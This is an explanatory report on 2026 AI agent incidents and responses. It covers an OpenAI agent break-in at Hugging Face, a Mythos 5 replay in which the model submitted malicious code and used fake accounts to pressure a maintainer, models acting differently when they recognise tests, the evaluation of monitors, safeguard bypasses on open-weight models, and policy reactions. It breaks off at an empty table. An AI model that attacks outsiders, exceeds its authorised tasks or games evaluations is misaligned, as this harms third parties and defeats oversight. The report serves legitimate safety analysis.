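A fix is especially easy to overrate when it is tested on the incident that inspired it. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But it had also used its investigation of the incident to make its monitor better at recognising the agents' behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the break-in is no longer a fair test of it. OpenAI would learn more by testing the monitor on another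 company's incident, one its own engineers had not studied.

Anthropic built simulations based partly on other companies' incidents. It also measured how often its models misread evidence to justify their actions, using an evaluation it had kept out of training. Extra alignment training reduced this biased reasoning on that evaluation, which is better evidence of a general improvement than success on a copy of the original task.

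Searches of old records can also miss incidents in places nobody thought to look. Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including one that recorded a break-in in January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. The second search is much more reassuring than the first, mainly because it covered activities that nobody had suspected.

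### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, has made the most detailed public attempt to test whether newer models would repeat an incident. In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. It had run the evaluation 122 times, and agents took 19 unapproved actions on the live internet across ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

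In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm.

The institute then replayed the attack with a simulated internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on as memory, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, and it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

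With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Five of the other six models in this part of the study also often attacked in situations where they had acknowledged the harm when asked. A developer therefore cannot check a fix by asking a model what it would do.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking task and a clear target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task. The table compares six of the models and includes the results of Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident.

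| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Main reason given for holding back in the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% | Harmful or outside the task |
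| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – | Practical obstacles |

Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked much less often in both tests, but how much they improved depends heavily on the test. Opus 5 looks almost completely fixed in the first column but far from it in the second. A company that published only the more favourable figure would badly mislead customers.

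Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 also made zero attacks for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged an attack harmful or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as those that stopped Mythos 5 from opening accounts. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if the obstacles were easier to overcome. Counting attacks is not enough to distinguish a well-behaved agent from one that could not find a way to attack.

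### When a model recognises the test

The newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test more often. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the purpose of the test in 45% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether later models were better aligned or better at recognising such tests.

Suppose a repaired model completes 3,000 runs without a failure but recognises 2,700 of them as tests of its behaviour. Only the other 300 are good evidence of what it does when it believes nobody is checking, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 runs to one in 100. Even some of those 300 may not be good evidence, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

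A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, because it may attack knowing that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated when it attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says the setting is fake.

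Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, but they are unlikely to remove it. They should at least publish how often a model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and whether it behaved differently when it did. A fall in attacks among runs with no sign of suspicion is much stronger evidence that a fix worked than a fall in the overall rate.

### A test that stopped a release

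Test results matter most when they can change a decision. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

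The decision is good evidence that a model OpenAI wanted to sell could fail the company's tests, but it is weaker evidence about models that pass. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the release alone cannot show whether the new model behaves better in general or only on the tests.

An unsafe model is more likely to pass a safety test if the developer can keep testing new versions. If each of five unsafe versions has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. A developer should therefore disclose how many versions it tried and save some tests for the final candidate. It should also set the pass mark in advance, since a company under pressure to release a model can usually find reasons to excuse a narrow failure.

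### What to require before a restart

The evidence required for a restart should depend on what a failure could affect. A hacking test can resume once the developer has shown that the agents can't get out of the test network, even if nobody fully understands why they misbehaved. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Ideally, partners should do this inside a second sealed environment. Anthropic also asks them to confirm that every task has a solution.

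Agents that work with live systems need stronger evidence, because isolation cannot fully protect the people they deal with. Before they resume, a developer should have:

- a limit on acceptable failures, set in advance, and enough clean runs to support it at the planned level of use;
- results from scenarios that played no part in designing the fix, with separate figures for runs in which the model suspected a test;
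- a monitor that catches planted violations, including some in which the agent writes that nothing is real; and
- a live drill in which staff stop an agent before it could do serious harm.

Someone who is not responsible for the product's release date should check this evidence. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do so, if their agreements allow it. Anthropic has set conditions for returning to normal work before. In the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria that each team had to meet before going back.

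The restart should happen in stages. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Smaller runs are a sensible first step, but they may understate the danger, because the agents most involved in the Hugging Face break-in used unusually large amounts of reasoning.

A developer planning a million runs could begin with 10,000 and stop at the first serious failure. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, the chance of completing those 10,000 runs without a failure is about one in 22,000. The developer would almost certainly discover the problem after one failure instead of 1,000, provided it noticed the failure straight away. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip in its logs, by which time a developer could have finished all million runs.

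## What can still be done once the capability has spread?

A staged restart protects people only from models that the developer controls. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (ways of using a software flaw to attack a system) from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted security teams. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic can no longer make this ability unavailable, whatever it does to its own models.

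### How a capability spreads

The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once someone reaches a given level of ability, matching it quickly becomes cheaper. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this makes AI unlike nuclear weapons, which still require large amounts of enriched uranium. An attacker who wants to break into a power grid needs only a model good enough for that task, not the best one available. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before (*Open-weight models*).

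Using a model also gets cheaper. The UK's AISI ran models through a long simulated attack on a company network. A run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone its current abilities and a starting point for building more. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier, and changed only the later stages of training. According to Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, this more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Other developers with enough skill and computing power could similarly improve a model they have downloaded, so a model that was fairly safe on release may not stay that way.

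Developers can also copy a closed model without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that unauthorised copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

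Theft would be the fastest route, because a thief could copy a model's weights before its release. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked deterring governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the top priority in AI security, and they put tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights in their top ten. These rankings show how seriously the experts take theft, but don't estimate how likely it is.

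### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on an index that combines many tests (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

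The figure changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. The average lag is steadier. Epoch AI found that it was four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models could complete.

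Hacking ability matters more than general ability for repeats of the 2026 incidents, and open-weight models probably lag further behind closed models in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

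The measured lag can vary by months depending on the test. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was about six months behind in general ability but only four months behind on hacking, the reverse of the usual pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do in an unfamiliar system.

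A model can also be less reliable than an earlier one even if its best attempt is just as good. NIST (2026) reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated company attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the best closed models had completed it in six or seven. But an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

All these estimates measure the lag from the public release of a closed model. Companies have stronger models they have not released, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer.

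### Which responses stop working

Recall is the first measure to stop working. Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because they knew which airlines had one, but nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

Account bans also become less effective. An extortionist whom Anthropic bans from Claude can switch to an open-weight model that is a few months behind. Anthropic usually cannot see what a banned user does next, so such moves are hard to document. A ban is still worthwhile because it delays the extortionist and forces them to use a weaker model, but it becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up.

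Companies that host open-weight models still have some control over their users, since they can monitor requests and close accounts, but this control is not dependable. When Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack copies of a web browser, no host refused their requests, and the requests triggered no safeguards. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could give the same description.

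Safeguards inside the model are weaker still. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Its researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so independent results would be more convincing. But AISI had similar results with earlier open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and repeating the request a few times was enough to overcome the refusal. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing.

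The clearest demonstration of the problem is a worm, or self-spreading program, that University of Toronto researchers presented in June 2026. According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), it needed only a publicly available model on local hardware, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account. However, the researchers ran it on an isolated, deliberately vulnerable network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary defences such as patching and revoking stolen passwords would still block its spread. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that account bans have limits than that such a worm would succeed on a well-defended network.

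### When many actors can cause an incident

The value of controlling the largest developers depends on how much of the risk comes from them. Suppose 100 actors have a dangerous capability, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing an incident in a given year. The chance of at least one incident that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Perfectly controlling the five largest would still leave 95 actors and lower the chance only to about 62%.

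The result is very different if each of the five largest actors has a 10% chance of causing an incident and each of the other 95 has a 0.1% chance. The total chance of an incident is 46%, and perfect control of those five cuts it to 9%. The table includes a third option, a defence that halves every actor's chance of causing an incident.

| How the risk is divided | No new measures | Perfect control of the five largest | Defences that halve every actor's risk |
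|---|---|---|---|
| 100 actors at 1% each | 63% | 62% | 39% |
| Five at 10% each, 95 at 0.1% each | 46% | 9% | 26% |

Controlling a few developers is by far the better choice if they account for most of the risk, but if the risk is spread evenly, even a mediocre defence that works against everyone reduces it much more than perfect control of a few.

As a capability spreads, the risk moves from the second row of the table towards the first. If the 95 smaller actors' risk rises from 0.1% to 1% each, the chance of an incident rises from 9% to 62%, even if the five largest remain under perfect control. Having more small actors also raises the chance, which would be 63% with a thousand of them at 0.1% each.

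The calculation assumes the actors are independent, but many of them may run the same open-weight model with the same fault. A year with no incident would then be more likely than the table shows, but a bad year could bring several incidents at once.

Incidents caused by the most advanced agents are probably still closer to the second row, because few companies can train such agents. Criminal hacking with AI is closer to the first. Better monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore do a lot to prevent their own agents from causing another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but much less to stop criminals from attacking a similar company with a downloaded model.

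### The adaptation period

Toner proposes treating a capability's spread as a deadline for preparing defenses. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, the people who will have to defend against the capability can see what it does and prepare. AISI calls a similar idea "preparation time".

The period for automated exploit-building lasted four to five months if it ended with GLM-5.3, as Fasano and colleagues believe. Barry's estimate suggests it may have lasted longer, because a lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Defenders cannot safely plan around the longer estimate, because they may not learn the period has ended until somebody attacks them.

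Defenders also need time to act on what they learn. Suppose an open-weight model catches up after six months, and a hospital needs nine months to replace its vulnerable systems. The hospital is exposed for three months if it starts at once, and for five if it hears about the danger two months late. Telling the hospital promptly would therefore help it as much as persuading the model's developer to delay the release by two months.

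Toner suggests two ways to gain time. Developers can delay the release of dangerous capabilities, and researchers can get better at forecasting them, so that preparation begins before they appear. For example, companies already test how much their models help novices make biological weapons.

Forecasting has limits. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", even though it had deliberately trained the model on such tasks. Outsiders with less information are likely to make worse forecasts. A new training method could also improve models that people have already downloaded, which would leave no adaptation period. Toner concedes that very fast progress, with several new dangers arriving together, could overwhelm this approach.

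### Controls on chips and DNA

Some activities still depend on a few suppliers, even after the AI model has spread. Governments can try to control those suppliers instead of the model's users.

Governments can use export controls on advanced chips to limit who can build a frontier model, because training one may take hundreds of thousands of chips in one data centre, which is hard to hide. Toner considers this realistic for the most advanced systems but useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement. The Toronto worm needed so little hardware that export controls could not have prevented it.

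The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that chip controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from the public, because openly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. The lag might have been even shorter without the controls, but nobody can observe that directly, so it is hard to tell how much time they have gained. The short lag does show that chip controls are not enough to keep a capability scarce for years.

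Another safeguard is screening DNA orders, because someone who gets instructions from an AI model for making a dangerous virus may still have to buy synthetic DNA. The supplier can compare orders with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. This works whichever model the customer used, or if they used none. Toner recommends stronger screening, as do Kapoor and Narayanan.

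The argument for screening is good, but it doesn't include figures on how many dangerous orders screening stops. Screening also depends on nearly every supplier taking part, since a customer who fails one company's check can try another. Suppliers are much easier for a government to supervise than AI users, because there are a limited number of them, while anyone with a computer could use AI. Screening has no equivalent for hacking, because an attacker doesn't need a supplier to ship anything.

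### Faster patching and early access

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before it reaches users in an update, and during this "patch gap" anyone can study the change and work out what was wrong. Turning that information into an attack used to take time and expertise.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. The fastest attack took 12 hours. Each cost about $1,000 in computing, although the research as a whole cost over $100,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed at about the same total cost, which suggests that differences between products still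 matter. This is only weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random time in the week and ships with the next update. An attacker who needs two days to build an attack will finish before the update five times out of seven. With daily updates, that attacker would always be too late, but one who needed only 12 hours would still beat the update half the time.

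An update protects only the people who install it. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that caused worldwide disruption, both used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. A hospital may delay an update because installing it could interrupt a scanner or an old records system. Releasing patches faster will therefore help browser users, whose software largely updates itself, more than organisations that have to test each change by hand.

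Giving defenders early access to a model lets them find flaws before attackers can. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the best evidence that an adaptation period can be useful, but the figure only covers flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. A large programme also produces many fixes, which attackers can study to learn how to exploit systems that haven't been updated, so it works much better alongside faster updates.

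Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to find some serious flaws, but rarely enough to get fixes to everyone who needs them. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for ongoing access to their most capable hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains.

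Both programmes favour organisations that a developer already knows and trusts. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have fewer security staff. Such organisations may need somebody to fix their security flaws as well as list them.

### Wider resilience

These measures will not stop all harm, so society also needs ways to limit and repair the harm that gets through. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, and argues that policy has focused too much on changing what AI systems can do. Its framework covers three other kinds of intervention: avoiding harmful use, defending against the harmful use that still occurs, and remedying the damage.

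AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* applies this framework to spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a convincing message to a particular person, often to steal money. Laws against fraud may deter some criminals. If an AI-written message still reaches an accountant, a rule requiring a second person to confirm large payments by phone can stop the transfer. If the money is sent anyway, the bank may be able to freeze it. None of these steps requires anyone to know which model wrote the message.

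There is some historical evidence that defenses can improve after a dangerous capability has spread. After early internet worms, software companies improved their testing and patching, and paid people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments did not respond to the worms by restricting access to computers. Powerful tools for finding software flaws automatically have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

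The comparison with older tools is weaker than it looks, because those tools could find a flaw but a skilled person usually had to turn it into an attack. GLM-5.3 did both in the Firefox experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was painful, and that teenagers could bring down major websites before defences improved. A similar transition could do more damage now that hospitals and power companies depend on networked computers.

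Resilience is also slow because nobody is in charge of it. A government can order five AI companies to change their practices within weeks, but it may take years to pass budgets and replace equipment in thousands of hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains why politicians find restrictions on AI companies more attractive. They propose improving ordinary policymaking instead, which is the right long-term aim but is unlikely to happen within an adaptation period of a few months.

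### Limiting spread or keeping models open

The main argument for limiting spread is that a release cannot be undone. A developer can restrict a closed model the same day it turns out to be dangerous, but a dangerous open-weight model remains a threat for as long as the flaws it can exploit exist. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

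Supporters of open models worry about who would control the technology if models were closed. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Users can also run an open-weight model without sending private data to another company, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the copy that users depend on. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who use a small model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants, even without a signal.

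Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers need such tools as much as the large organisations that closed-model companies choose as partners. This is a good reason to give more defenders access, but they could get it before attackers do.

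Kapoor and Narayanan add that a government serious about stopping the spread would have to keep expanding its restrictions, from open-weight models to access to closed ones and perhaps to published research. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

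Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is weak evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, because investigators often take months to trace an attack, and a model running on a criminal's own computer leaves no records with its developer.

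The two sides disagree more about permanent restrictions than temporary ones. Toner opposes trying to stop the spread indefinitely but supports delaying it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release could give defenders more time if governments run them well. A delay of a few months for models with a large new hacking ability would keep most of the benefits of openness, provided defenders had wide access in the meantime. The length of the delay should depend on how quickly organisations can fix the flaws that defenders find.

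No single government could enforce such a delay everywhere. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models for hacking risks does not so far cover open-source models. Even if it did, a Chinese company such as Z.ai could publish its next model without taking part.

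## Does a first event lead governments to act?

Delaying the release of dangerous models would require rules that most governments have so far avoided. Many people who work on AI policy expect this to change after what they call a warning shot, a frightening incident that falls short of catastrophe but could lead people to act against a larger danger. Some past disasters have led to laws and treaties. After the Hugging Face break-in, US politicians made many announcements, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law restricting frontier developers.

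### How attention becomes policy

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls in five stages:

1. Experts know about the problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem.
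4. Interest fades as people become discouraged or bored, and another problem takes its place.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but institutions set up during the second stage keep working on it.

Downs expected problems in the fifth stage to get more attention and effort, on average, than problems the public had never discovered. Governments that want a lasting effect should therefore create institutions early in the cycle, because few people will press for them later.

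The political scientist Thomas Birkland called the disasters that start such cycles focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected US politics. Earthquakes led Congress to discuss how to prevent damage, whereas hurricanes mostly led it to discuss relief. This was partly because scientists and engineers had organised to press for earthquake safety, and hurricanes had no comparable group.

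The Exxon Valdez oil spill shows how a focusing event can break a deadlock. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s. The tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, drawing on bills it had already debated.

Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. This timing gives officials and companies little chance to prepare their own version of events. AI incidents often don't meet the last condition. Some OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board eight weeks before the company publicly disclosed the incident, and OpenAI wrote most of the first detailed account.

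### Two studies of warning shots

Among the four main cases in a recent study of warning shots and international agreements, the fastest agreement followed the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, which spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early warning and one on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was a member.

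The Three Mile Island accident harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty, but within nine months US nuclear operators had set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and compare their performance. After Chernobyl, operators worldwide used the institute as a model.

The third case is the hole in the ozone layer, which scientists discovered in 1985. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible, but researchers had first warned about those chemicals in 1974. By the time of the discovery, the UN had a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. Covid-19 did far more harm than any of the other three events, yet the pandemic agreement took over three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the US.

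The study concludes that agreements are more likely if five conditions already hold: a capable institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is ready. This is plausible, but four cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. It is also easier to recognise afterwards that governments' interests aligned. The Reagan administration generally opposed regulation, so an observer in 1985 might have concluded that those interests did not align on ozone.

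The researchers picked well-documented events that people often cite in debates about AI, and made sure that the outcomes varied. This is a reasonable way to look for explanations, but it can't show how often warnings succeed. Suppose 100 events could have served as warnings and ten led to agreements. If all ten successes became famous but only nine of the 90 failures did, the success rate among famous cases would be 53%, compared with 10% among all cases.

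A second study examines whether a warning could persuade society to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all humans. It assumes that building such a system with current knowledge would kill everyone, so it counts a response as a success only if it is strong enough to prevent that. To succeed, an event has to be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People also have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development as a result. The researchers add an eighth criterion, a ready policy response, but leave it out of their grading.

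One study grades five commonly discussed scenarios: a pandemic caused with AI's help, three military or police uses of AI, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The pandemic would certainly frighten people, but investigators might never prove that AI had contributed, and governments might want more AI to develop vaccines. After a cyberattack, people might similarly demand better AI defences. The study concludes that there may never be a warning that leads to an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one.

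If an event had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of the seven graded criteria, it would meet all of them only 8% of the time. But society may get several warnings, and the chance that at least one of ten independent events would meet all seven criteria is 58%. Both calculations are unrealistic because they assume independence. Sudden events also tend to be visceral, so the criteria are correlated, and whatever prevents a backlash after one event may prevent it after the next.

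A bigger limitation is that the researchers did not study the scenarios closest to the events of 2026, in which an AI system is caught trying to escape or has escaped. They list these only as subjects for future work.

### What followed the Hugging Face break-in

The table lists the main US responses, along with two measures that help to show what was already under way.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Connection to the break-in | Status in early December |
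|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on reviewing models before release | Came earlier | Voluntary for developers |
| 23 July | Original FRONTIER Act | Probably drafted earlier | Not law; a revised version exists |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Probably indirect | A request to the government |
| 4 August to 1 October | States' demands for records | Direct | Subpoenas legally require OpenAI to provide information |
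| September | Bill to ban superintelligence | Continues an older campaign | Not law |
| 29 September | Safety accord with six companies | Probably partial | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December |
| 4 October | White House task force | Probably partial | Working to a 120-day limit |
| By 4 December | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Probably partial | Not law |

State investigators responded most directly. On 4 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama opened an investigation on 24 August and issued a subpoena (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity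 incident notices*). The subpoenas legally oblige OpenAI to hand over information, but they do not require it or any other company to change how it tests agents.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its 1,134 first-day signatories all came from companies building frontier models and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

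Organising so many people at rival companies probably took more than a week, so the break-in may have drawn attention to the letter without causing it. The break-in seems to have affected OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

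### The White House accord and task force

The White House was already taking more interest in frontier models before the break-in. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that it was negotiating with AI companies in May over their models' fast-growing abilities, and that the companies saw cooperation as a way to avoid harsher measures. President Trump's order of 2 June let the government review the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers agreed. According to Fortune (2026), Trump had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead.

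On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the president. It contained no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the White House task force agreed on the first four. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, but companies face no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Further deadlines, for control standards and reviews by company boards, fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

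Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September, but it only made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The safety commitments are in the accord, which is voluntary.

The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force, which Trump announced on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

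The break-in was probably one reason for the accord and the task force, but not the only one. The White House had chosen voluntary cooperation in June, and OpenAI's agents were back in the news in September because of the German wiki. The task force demanded incident reports in October, after Anthropic's disclosure about visa forms. A first event may therefore have part of its effect later, by making politicians and journalists take the next one more seriously.

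### Congress and the three federal bills

Some members of Congress had also started working on AI legislation before July. A House bill of 25 June would have required developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It already included independent audits, incident reporting and different requirements for developers of different sizes, so its sponsors had almost certainly drafted most of it before they heard about the break-in.

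Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that Trump still opposed regulation and Congress was far from a consensus.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and what developers have to do.

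| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
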